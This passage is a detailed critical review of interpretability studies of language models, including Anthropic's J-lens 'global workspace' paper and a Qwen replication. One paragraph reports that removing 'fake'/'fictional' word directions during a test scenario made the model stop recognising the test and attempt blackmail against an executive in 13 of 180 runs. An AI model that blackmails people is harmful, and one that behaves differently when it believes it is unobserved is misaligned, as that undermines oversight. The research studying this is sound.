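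An intervention supports the causal claim. In LLaMA3-8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token prevented the massive activation, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In models that build up massive activations in several stages, removing one stage only partly restored the entropy, while removing all of them eliminated the compression.

The intervention also changes what later layers compute, because they can no longer use the first token as an attention sink. A simpler check would leave the model unchanged and exclude the first token from the entropy calculation. If entropy no longer fell in the middle layers, the valley would be little evidence about the tokens that carry the text's content.

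Those tokens evidently still carry much information. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on each layer's activations, and accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 percent of the way through the network, where entropy was lowest. On 32 tasks such as clustering and retrieval, these layers outperformed early and late ones by 10 to 20 percent. The researchers suggest that compression helps with such tasks by discarding irrelevant detail. But most of the measured compression comes from one nearly constant vector, so the middle layers may do well for unrelated reasons.

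A model's representations can also actually collapse into a few dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares small models that differ only in their random seeds, using the PR of the vectors that each layer assigns to vocabulary tokens. In the five runs that converged, the PR averaged 98 to 107 out of 768 over the first five layers. In the runs that the study excluded as failures, it averaged 30 to 46, and in two of them it fell to 2.2 and 1.1 at a single layer. Their low effective dimension also made the failed models score higher on the study's measure of how easy a model is to interpret, because there was less variety left to predict.

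### Thirty components out of thousands

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) avoided the problem of very long vectors by scaling each one to length 1 before running PCA. They studied six open models with 6 to 32 billion parameters on six word-pair tasks, such as matching countries to their capitals. Each task had 200 prompts, each with five solved examples and one unsolved query.

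The first 30 principal components held between 40 and 90 percent of the variance, depending on the model and the task. The streams have around 5,000 dimensions, so 30 components would hold about 0.6 percent if the variance were spread evenly. The activity on these prompts was therefore highly concentrated, and a few tokens with enormous activations can't be the reason.

The prompts may be why a few components capture so much of the variance. They all use the same layout and the same "Q:" and "A:" labels, and many of the words come from narrow categories. In Lee and Vijayan's plots, the query words, separators and answers form distinct clusters. The differences between three cluster centres span at most two dimensions, so a few components can capture a lot of variance just by separating the parts of the template. A varied sample of ordinary text would probably need more components to reach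 the same percentage.

Lee and Vijayan also tested what some of the components do. For each one, they measured how well the positions of the query and the separator predicted the position of the answer. Then, in five layers, they pushed the last separator by the same amount along either the three best-predicted components or the three worst. In Pythia-12B, GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-J-6B, pushing along the best three changed the answer in 96 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 1 to 25 percent for the worst three. In Gemma 3 27B, pushing along the best three changed 70 and 72 percent of answers on two tasks but only 9 percent on the third.

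The pushes were the same size, so a larger disturbance can't explain the difference. Both sets came from the same 30 high-variance components, so high variance alone doesn't make a direction important for a task.

### Variation around the predicted token

Guda starts from the token the model is about to predict. For each prompt, the analysis splits the residual stream at the last position into four mutually orthogonal parts.

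1. P is the part along the unembedding vector of the predicted token.
2. D is the part along the leading principal components of what remains, calculated across all the prompts. The PR determines how many components to include.
3. S is the part along the leading components once P and D are gone.
4. F is everything else, which takes up about 99 percent of the dimensions.

Guda describes D as close to the prediction and F as distant from it. "Close" and "distant" refer only to the order of D and F in the variance ranking, because D, S and F are all at right angles to the predicted token's vector.

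On a set of short questions, the PR of D averaged 3.97 across ten instruction-tuned models and ranged from 2.9 to 7.2 across eight base models. It showed no clear relationship with the stream's width. It was 4.0 in both Llama 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, and Llama 70B, which has 8,192. Guda concludes that models read out their predictions through a narrow interface that stays the same size as the models grow.

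The choice of prompts may explain this more simply. The 224 prompts are 14 questions, each worded 16 ways, and the averages of 14 groups can span at most 13 dimensions in a model of any width. On 96 story openings, which vary much more, the PR of D averaged 13.6 and reached 23.4 in one model. In follow-up tests, Guda found that adding clutter or rephrasing the questions barely changed the spread of variance, but covering more distinct items with the same number of prompts widened it substantially.

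The PR of D therefore depends heavily on how many strong distinctions the prompts contain. Two models that see the same 14 questions should give similar results even if one is twice as wide, and neither result measures how many directions the model uses for text in general. The evidence on width is also weak, because with ten models the reported correlation of 0.27 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.8. The data make growth in proportion to width unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest increase.

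### Is an angle of 84 to 87 degrees unusual?

Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction is nearly perpendicular to the principal axes of variation. The average angle over all layers was 83.8 degrees for the short questions, 86.7 for the story openings and 85.8 for a set that mixed languages, code and mathematics. Guda attributes this to models keeping most of their variation out of the predicted token's direction so that it doesn't interfere with the choice of token.

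In high dimensions, however, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles. The expected result also depends on how many axes the calculation includes. Guda doesn't state that number, but calls the measure a mean principal angle, which suggests the angle between one direction and the subspace that a set of axes spans. For a random direction in d dimensions and a subspace of k dimensions, the cosine of that angle is about √(k/d). The table gives the results for a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

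| Principal axes included | Typical angle by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1° |
| 4 | 88.2° |
| 12 | 86.9° |
| 30 | 85.1° |
| 50 | 83.7° |

If the calculation used 12 to 50 axes, the reported angles are close to what chance would give. If it used only a few, the predicted token's direction is closer to the main axes than a random direction would be. For example, an angle of 84 degrees to a single axis puts 1.1 percent of the direction's squared length along that axis, about 45 times the chance level. Either way, the angles don't show that the model turns its variation away from the prediction.

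At the last layer, the angle for the short questions falls to about 73 degrees. An angle that small would occur by chance only with about 350 axes, and 224 prompts can't define that many, so the prediction and the main axes of variation clearly overlap there.

Repeating the analysis with another token's unembedding vector would better test whether the predicted token matters. Guda lists this as an open question. The existing comparison uses ordinary PCA, with no anchor, and concerns how tightly activations cluster locally. In every model, D is the most clustered part and F the least. Ordinary PCA reproduced 80 percent of this gradient for the short questions but only 46 percent for the most varied prompts. Removing the predicted token's direction therefore makes some difference, but removing a competing token's direction might make just as much.

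### A reversal that subtraction may cause

Guda found it surprising that F "anti-discriminates" between groups of prompts. In D, prompts from the same group point in more similar directions than prompts from different groups, but in F they point in less similar directions in 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set.

Subtracting what a group has in common can produce this reversal without any special structure in the model. If two prompts in a group have the values 11 and 9 along some direction, removing their average of 10 leaves 1 and −1, which are opposites. The remainders of prompts from different groups have no such relationship. In a group of m prompts, removing the group's average leaves an average correlation of about −1/(m − 1) between members. D and S aren't exactly the group averages, but they capture much of what separates the groups, so removing them should have a similar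 effect.

If this account is right, the reversal should be stronger in smaller groups. In the highest-variance part of F, the average size of Guda's effect was 0.15 for the short questions (16 prompts per group), 0.25 for the story openings (8 per group) and 0.44 for the most varied set (4 per group). But the sets also differ in how varied they are, and Guda attributes the trend to this. Running the decomposition on artificial data with group averages and random noise, but no other structure, would show how much of the reversal the method creates.

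### Scrambling directions while the model writes

Guda tested whether the parts have different functions. While ten models continued 80 story openings, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one part of the stream at every generated token, about 70 percent of the way through the network. The rotation preserves that part's length but scrambles its direction. The table gives the average position, counting from zero, of the first token that differed from the model's normal output, and the share of outputs that changed in kind or became incoherent. A typical change in kind is a comment on the story instead of a continuation.

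| Part scrambled | Dimensions | First changed token | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.17 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Leading part of F | 33–51 | 6.52 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random directions | 12 | 22.86 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

D affected the output sooner than S in all ten models. The results for S and the leading part of F were statistically indistinguishable, so the boundary between S and F does not seem to mark a change of function. Guda treats the parts as cuts through a continuous ordering, which fits these results.

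The random control matches D in number of dimensions but not in how much of a vector's squared length is rotated. Twelve random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space hold about 0.3 percent of a vector's squared length on average. D consists of the directions with the most variance, so it probably holds far more. If it held 10 percent, scrambling it would move the vector about six times as far as scrambling the random directions. Some of the gap between 1.17 and 22.86 is therefore probably due to the vector being moved farther when D is scrambled.

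Guda acknowledges that the random subspace is "not a totally clean null", but for a different reason, which is that it sometimes overlaps directions that matter. That would understate the gap. A fairer control would choose other directions and change the vector by the same length, as Lee and Vijayan did with their pushes. Energy may not explain everything, though. The leading part of F holds 23 to 31 percent of F's energy, yet scrambling it took longer to affect the output than scrambling D.

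The same issue affects Guda's claim that direction matters much more than length. When Guda changed F once, early in the network, scrambling its direction shifted the model's next-token probabilities by 2.85 nats, while halving its length shifted them by only 0.047. But scrambling moves F by about 1.4 times its length, and halving moves it by only half its length. If F makes up most of the vector, normalization also undoes much of the halving.

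### Low variance and low information

The PR measures how evenly variance is spread, not how much information the activations encode. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and 1,000 others have a variance of 0.1 each. The PR is about 4, even though half the variance lies in the 1,000 low-variance directions. Each of those could record a separate fact about the text. A direction that takes the value 0.3 for "yes" and −0.3 for "no" carries as much information as one that takes 10 and −10, provided later layers can read it reliably.

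Guda's results for F show that a model can depend heavily on directions outside its leading components. F has much less variance per dimension than D or S, but scrambling it once had over 50 times as much effect on the next-token probabilities as scrambling D once. Most of that is because F covers thousands of dimensions. Later layers also reversed a single early rotation that had turned D by more than 100 degrees, bringing it back to within 2 degrees of its normal direction in the seven models that do not split their MLPs into separate experts.

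The most damaging intervention scrambled, at every step, up to 64 directions within F along which the stream changes most from one generated token to the next. This made 92.3 percent of outputs incoherent. The energy of these directions was not matched to that of the other parts either, so the size of the effect is hard to compare. But they lie outside D and S by construction, so the leading components of a PCA across prompts would not include them. Which directions have high variance therefore depends on whether one compares different prompts or successive tokens of the same text.

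## Do models hold a privileged set of directions for concepts they can put into words?

Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic instead looked for directions that make a model more likely to say particular words. They report that these directions form a privileged set. In Anthropic's Claude models, these directions represent concepts that a model can name on request and intermediate reasoning steps that never appear in its output.

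The tests are based on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that people can report and reason with only the small part of their brain activity that reaches many specialized systems at once. If a language model has something similar, it should also use the directions for concepts it can put into words when it reasons, but should not need them for routine processing. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layer numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 100 by depth.

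### A direction for every word

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when each coordinate at an earlier layer ℓ changes slightly. The change can affect the same token position or, through attention, any later one. Gurnee and colleagues calculated Jacobians on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens and averaged them:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t) over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

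This gives one d × d matrix J per layer. Multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by J gives W_U J, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row is a J-lens vector, the direction at that layer that on average most raises the token's logit now or later.

Suppose the remaining layers turn a two-coordinate stream (a, b) into (a + b²/2, b). The Jacobian then has rows (1, b) and (0, 1), so its top row is (1, 0) where b is 0 and (1, 2) where b is 2. If half the contexts have b = 0 and half have b = 2, the average Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A token whose row in the unembedding matrix is (1, 0) therefore has the J-lens vector (1, 1).

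Averaging over texts separates a direction's general tendency from its use in one context. Moving the residual stream towards "spider" may raise the logit for "8" in a question about legs, but in most texts it won't. The average therefore mostly keeps the direction's link to the word "spider".

To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) computes softmax(W_U norm(Jh)) and ranks the tokens by their scores. The older logit lens leaves out J, as if every layer used the same directions as the final layer. The tuned lens trains a linear map at each layer to predict the final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens found the steps most often, although it was the worst at predicting the next token. On a question with the intermediate step "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards,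 while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

The J-lens vectors rotate with the model, so claims about them concern functional directions, not coordinates.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The J-lens vectors can't be a basis because there is one for each token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions. The same activation can therefore be written as a combination of them in many ways. In the middle layers, they also spread over most of the stream's dimensions and may span the entire stream, in which case their span wouldn't distinguish any part of the stream from the rest.

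Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space by sparsity. It contains every point that is a sum of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, where k is typically no more than 25. The sums that use one particular set of k vectors form a cone, and the J-space is the union of the cones for every possible set.

For example, take three vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. If k is 1, the J-space consists of three rays. The sum of two unit vectors from different rays points directly away from the third ray, so it lies outside the J-space, whereas a subspace would contain it. If k is 2, the cones fill the whole plane and every activation belongs to the J-space. The definition is therefore informative only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of k is somewhat arbitrary.

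An algorithm called gradient pursuit splits an activation in two by approximating it with a sparse sum of J-lens vectors. The sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is the remainder. The remainder may still be a combination of J-lens vectors, but it would take many of them to describe it well.

### The circularity objection

The J-lens selects vectors for their effect on the output, so they should be good at changing it. Gurnee and colleagues say that some relationship with the model's output is expected by construction. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, likewise call reportability "the very thing the J-space was built to capture".

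An experiment can avoid this objection by finding an effect that does not follow from how the vector was chosen, such as a change to a word other than the one it was chosen for. It could also compare J-lens vectors with directions that affect the output just as strongly but are unrelated to words. Gurnee and colleagues ran many experiments of the first kind, but their controls seldom match the J-lens vectors in how strongly they affect the output.

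### Reporting a concept

In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. When the category was sports, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the residual stream, the model answered "Rugby" instead. The swap changes an activation with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" into one with 1 unit of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged.

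The swap shows that the J-space affects the model's output. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that the J-space could instead have been like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. However, any direction that raises the logit for "Rugby" would also pass the swap test.

The main test is whether the J-space component of a concept's representation has more effect than the rest. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about it, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then used 16 J-lens vectors to split the resulting concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, and random directions would capture some of that by chance.

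They repeated the swap with each part, scaled so that every change to the stream had the same size. A trial succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. Swaps succeeded in 88 percent of trials with pure J-lens vectors, 59 percent with the J-space components, and 5 percent with the remainders.

The remainder might have succeeded in those few trials because later layers recognized the concept and wrote it back into the J-space. To check, the researchers recorded the model's J-lens coordinates for the relevant words during a normal run. When they inserted the remainder again and held those coordinates at their recorded values at every position and layer, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

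Much of this contrast follows from the definition, so the results are weaker evidence of privilege than they look. Suppose the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is (1, 0) and the model's concept vector for rugby is (0.25, 0.97). The J-space component is then (0.25, 0), with about 6 percent of the squared length, and the remainder is (0, 0.97). Scaling both to length 1 enlarges the J-space component about fourfold and the remainder hardly at all. The remainder is also at right angles to the direction that raises the "Rugby" logit, so its average effect on that logit is zero to first order. The remainder should therefore have a success rate near zero whenever the word's own vector is among the 16.

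The clamp has a similar weakness. In the last layers, J-lens vectors nearly coincide with the rows of the unembedding matrix, so holding the coordinate for "Rugby" fixed there also holds its logit nearly fixed, however the information arrives. The test still shows that an average over unrelated texts predicts the effects of large changes in specific prompts, but it can't show that the J-space is privileged in any sense beyond its influence on words.

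A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it detected. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model processed the question, it reported lightning. The word did not become likely earlier in the response, so the vector did not just push towards "lightning" everywhere. J-space components worked nearly as well as pure J-lens vectors, while remainders produced few reports even at several times the strength. The unequal scaling in the main test therefore can't explain the whole difference.

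### Swapping an intermediate step

Reasoning is a more demanding test because swapping one word can change a different word in the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. "Spider" appears in the J-lens in the middle layers but not in the prompt or the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

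Gurnee and colleagues tried such swaps on 50 two-step factual questions. The answer matching the new intermediate concept became the most likely one in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Vectors from the logit and tuned lenses changed the answer less often in all three models.

The "spider" vector could contain a little of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would act directly on the answer. Neel Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), raises the related possibility that a general direction for Frenchness might contribute to both "France" and "Paris", with no separate reasoning step. In either case, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer should work at similar depths. But the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which Nanda considers good evidence against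 both explanations.

The researchers also repeated the main test on 90 two-step questions. Without using the J-lens, they computed a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging the activations from prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracting the average for all the concepts. They split each vector into a part built from 25 J-lens vectors, which typically explained 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. The table compares the results with those for naming an item.

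| What the researchers swapped | New item among five likeliest answers | New two-step answer likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

The two-step results are better evidence against circularity. If the concept changes from France to China, success means answering "Beijing", but the split and the clamp concern words that represent China, so the definition doesn't guarantee the difference between the components unless those words happen to include "Beijing". The remainder's 28 percent also shows that the remainder carries usable information about the concept. Most of its effect seems to depend on later layers turning that information into J-lens activity.

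An arithmetic experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on the J-lens. As Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the J-lens around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 came in the final layers. The researchers then estimated a direction for each value from average activations alone. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing the 42 altered it around layer 79, and changing the 49 altered it only in the last layers. The two methods gave the same order and nearly the same depths.

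In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 in the same problem made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number led to different answers because the model had different operations left to perform. A vector that only made the model more likely to say "63" would not produce both results.

Planned words can also affect the words before them. After a line ending in "night", the model normally ended its couplet with "coming fight". "Fight" already appeared in the J-lens at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" at every position changed the ending to "morning light". The vector for "light" therefore influenced the choice of "morning", even though the J-lens had not selected that vector for "morning".

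### One concept in several tasks

If the J-space carries concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use, the same swap should work for different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the new answer became the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

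Swaps between countries accounted for 42 of the 76 successes, from only 48 trials. Swaps of small number words never worked at normal strength. Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was weak in the J-lens. Perhaps the model works with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them don't match the J-lens vectors. The arithmetic swaps worked with larger numbers, so neither explanation can apply to numbers in general.

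Another experiment compared tasks that all depend on the language of a passage. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed the question, it identified a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for an author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. Results were similar for eight passages.

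The change of author is good evidence against circularity, because the researchers didn't choose either vector for its effect on authors' names. The unchanged continuation is harder to interpret, because the swap applied only to the question and the model could still draw on the Spanish text when continuing it.

A test of line lengths rules out that possibility by applying the swap at every position. Asked for the length of a line with 46 characters, the model answered 46. After the researchers swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65, and its answer for the number's first letter changed from "F" to "S". But when the model continued the passage, the swap did not affect where it broke the line. Number words were also almost absent from the J-lens while it did so, which left little to swap. The model evidently tracks line length in some other form and produces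 the number words when a question requires them.

Instructions can likewise change the J-space without changing the rest of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens, but a separate measure of whether the code looked like Python, with its J-space component removed, stayed near its normal level. Real Python code moved that measure much further. The circularity objection is weaker here because the experiment doesn't depend on changing the output. However, in a related experiment, mentioning a concept could raise it in the J-lens almost as much as asking the model to concentrate on it, so the word "Python" in the instruction could explain some of the rise.

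### Removing the J-space

To see what the model could do without the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word among the ten most likely next tokens, because removing it could stop the model from giving an answer it had already worked out. Heavier versions of the intervention covered more layers.

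The results for 14 tasks fell into three groups:

- **Little or no loss, even with the heaviest ablation:** multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, and judging grammatical acceptability.
- **Well below intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model:** decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, and writing sonnets.
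- **Dependent on written working:** mathematical word problems, which suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

Accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero under the heaviest ablation. The results on word problems fit the proposed role of the J-space, since a model that writes down an intermediate result needs to hold less of it internally.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the pattern as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. However, the five tasks on which performance held up all let the model choose from a few labels or options, or copy from a passage. Most of the tasks on which it got worse required the model to generate an answer that was not in the prompt. These included trivia questions, even though many require only one step of recall. Removing directions that promote words could make words harder to generate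 without affecting reasoning in particular. Leaving the directions for the most likely next tokens in place reduces this problem, but J-lens vectors also represent words the model may say later.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors may also have an effect because the change is large, which was a concern with Guda's scrambling experiment too. The researchers removed random directions as a control for two-step reasoning and ordinary text prediction, but unless they matched the size of the change, the control was much milder.

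The experiment that asked models to describe their stream of consciousness used stronger controls. Removing J-space activity made the descriptions more mechanical, whereas changes of the same size along other directions left the amount of experiential language almost unchanged. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain the effect. But before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58 percent of the points measured and "feeling" at 17 percent, so removing directions that promote those words should directly reduce experiential language. The same shift occurred in descriptions of other people, so the result is weak evidence about models' reports about themselves in particular.

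In another experiment, the researchers removed vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model during a test designed to tempt it to blackmail an executive. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. Nanda notes that removing the vectors may work by stopping the model from writing those words, which would change the text it then reasons from.

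In the other experiment, researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task. Its average dishonesty score on a separate test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although the test never asked for reflection. Removing 176 vectors for ethics-related words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. The training apparently changed uninterrupted behaviour largely through directions associated with those words. A comparison with 176 equally active but unrelated vectors would make that conclusion more secure.

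### How much the J-space holds

The J-lens gives mostly meaningless results in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the words it shows are more coherent and persist over many tokens. In the last layers, it mainly shows the next word of the output.

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active together, Gurnee and colleagues added them one at a time to a sparse approximation of the activation. They stopped when the next J-lens vector improved the approximation less than the next vector from an equally large random set. In the middle layers, the median count was about 25 vectors. With that many vectors, the J-lens set explained at most 10 percent more of the activation's variance than the random set did.

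Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several can represent one concept. When the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-lens at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When all 80 words on a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including words it had not reached yet. The category apparently activated its members' vectors together.

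The researchers also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to express activations as sparse combinations of learned feature directions. After they excluded features that mainly promote the next token, at most about 15 percent of SAE features aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others tracked details of syntax or formatting, such as section headings. The J-space therefore leaves out most of what the model represents. Calling it privileged also requires the evidence about function, because a small share of variance or features is not enough.

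One experiment supports the boundary at layer 38 without using the J-lens. The researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between the two.

### Do other parts of the model favour these directions?

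If many parts of a network use the J-space, the network's weights should respond strongly to J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues fed individual unit vectors into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of the output. They divided this length by the median for random directions and called the ratio the MLP gain. In the middle layers, J-lens vectors had a gain of roughly 10, compared with about 1 for the directions in which individual neurons write to the stream.

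The way the J-lens is calculated can itself produce high gain, whether or not the model has a workspace. J-lens vectors are selected for their effect on the output, so the vector before an MLP is calculated by working backwards through that MLP. If u is the vector after the MLP and M is the MLP's Jacobian, the vector before it is u + Mᵀu, ignoring attention and averaging. The added term shifts the vector towards directions to which the MLP responds strongly. Suppose M triples the first coordinate and erases the second. Then u = (1, 1) becomes (4, 1). When both vectors are scaled to length 1, M maps u to an output of length 2.12 and the new vector to one of length 2.91.

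Neither random directions nor neuron outputs control for this selection. A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors wouldn't either, because each rotated vector would be a random direction, which typically has a gain of about 1. A better control would be to multiply a randomly rotated copy of the unembedding matrix by the original J. The new vectors would also be selected for their effects on the final stream, but would not correspond to words. If their gain were also about 10, the J-space's link to words could not explain the high gain.

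SAE features provide a partial answer because the researchers trained the SAEs without the J-lens. Features that aligned with a few J-lens vectors had the highest gain. In the early middle layers, the most closely aligned features had even higher gain than J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the J-lens only approximates the true workspace. But they chose these features by their predicted effects on words, so the comparison is still partly circular.

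The attention test does include a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, which preserves the lengths and angles within the set. For each head, the researchers measured how strongly it passed on the vectors and whether it kept them distinct. A head that copies "France" well should produce output more similar to the "France" vector than to the "Spain" vector. The best 1 percent of heads for the J-lens vectors clearly outperformed the best 1 percent for the rotated copy on both measures.

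The rotation control rules out that the heads do well merely because of how the J-lens vectors are arranged relative to one another. Selection could still contribute, because the Jacobian also passes through attention heads and rotating the vectors removes their relationship to those heads.

When the researchers disabled the selected heads, only 67 percent of the top 25 J-lens words in the most affected layers stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 percent when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads. In the experiment with implanted thoughts, disabling the selected heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The selected heads therefore matter much more for reporting an implanted concept than for ordinary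 prediction.

### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, so it shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black" and "prompt injection" as two separate words. Gurnee and colleagues tried to address this with a "template lens", which estimates a direction for a longer word from average activations just before the word. It handled longer words much better in two-step questions, but sometimes showed the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

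Even a correct list of active words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. Some lists also make no sense to the researchers, who can't yet tell whether they reflect noise or unfamiliar concepts. Nanda doesn't consider the J-lens canonical and expects that probes or SAEs could find some of the same information.

Gurnee and colleagues have no rule for predicting which new tasks will depend on the J-space, and they have not identified what causes a concept to enter it. They chose the boundary between intermediate concepts and preparation for the next word by inspecting the results, without a principled definition. In the early layers, the model may have no concepts it can put into words, or the average Jacobian may be too crude to find them. Because nearly all their experiments used large production models, they don't know whether smaller models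 have a similar J-space, a less reliable one, or none.

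## What have independent tests of the J-space found?

Outsiders can't inspect the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, but the researchers released code for fitting a J-lens. Since July 2026, others have used it on models with public weights. Their results support the idea that a model holds intermediate concepts in a form people can read, but give much less support to the idea that J-lens vectors are the directions the model uses.

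### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review an advance draft of the paper. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They averaged the Jacobians over 25 texts of 128 tokens each, instead of 1,000 texts, and left out the first four tokens of each text because their vectors were unusually long. The small sample probably matters little, since *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that ten texts worked almost as well as 1,000 in Anthropic's own comparisons.

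| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Asking the model to think about a concept | Moderate success |
| Grouping layers into bands with similar J-spaces | Similar bands, but less distinct |
| Reading and swapping English concepts in other languages | Replicated |
| Reading the correct spelling of a mistyped word | Replicated |
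| Reading a concept that a passage only suggests | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Swapping the intermediate step of a two-step fact | Weak effect; swapping the answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme, multi-step arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda regards the core claims as replicated. That seems fair for reading concepts, but less so for reasoning. Qwen did not show the difference in depth between swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer. In Claude, that difference was the main evidence against simpler explanations, such as a shared direction for Frenchness, so those explanations remain possible in Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, because Qwen could answer only those in which the intermediate step and the answer were closely related.

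The rhyme and arithmetic experiments were among those that persuaded Nanda most when he read the original paper. Another involved a choice between options A and B. Claude seemed to work out whether the user was happy, then whether to repeat or switch its previous choice, and then which letter to give. It held the decision to repeat or switch at the full stop ending the user's message, where that decision had no obvious use for predicting the next word. Nanda could not think of a good alternative explanation. He attributes the failures in Qwen to possible experimental error or to Qwen being a weaker model, and either could be right. But for now, the best evidence that J-lens vectors carry the steps of a calculation comes only from Claude.

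The Qwen lens also showed a new pattern on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text, where it surfaced single tokens that stand for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does this mean". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to identify a pun or continue a rhyme. However, ablating the tokens or pushing at a single position had little effect. The researchers used the strongest push that left the model coherent, which could have disrupted other processing too. A follow-up, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, collects more cases.

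### A working memory, but not a canonical lens

Nanda expected something like the J-space before he saw the evidence, for reasons that don't involve the J-lens.

1. A model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down probably has to represent the 7 somewhere.
2. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, so the 7 must be there, probably as a direction.
3. Many parts of the network may produce or use the same concept, so it helps if they all use the same direction for it. For example, on reading "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago" before it knows which of them it will need.

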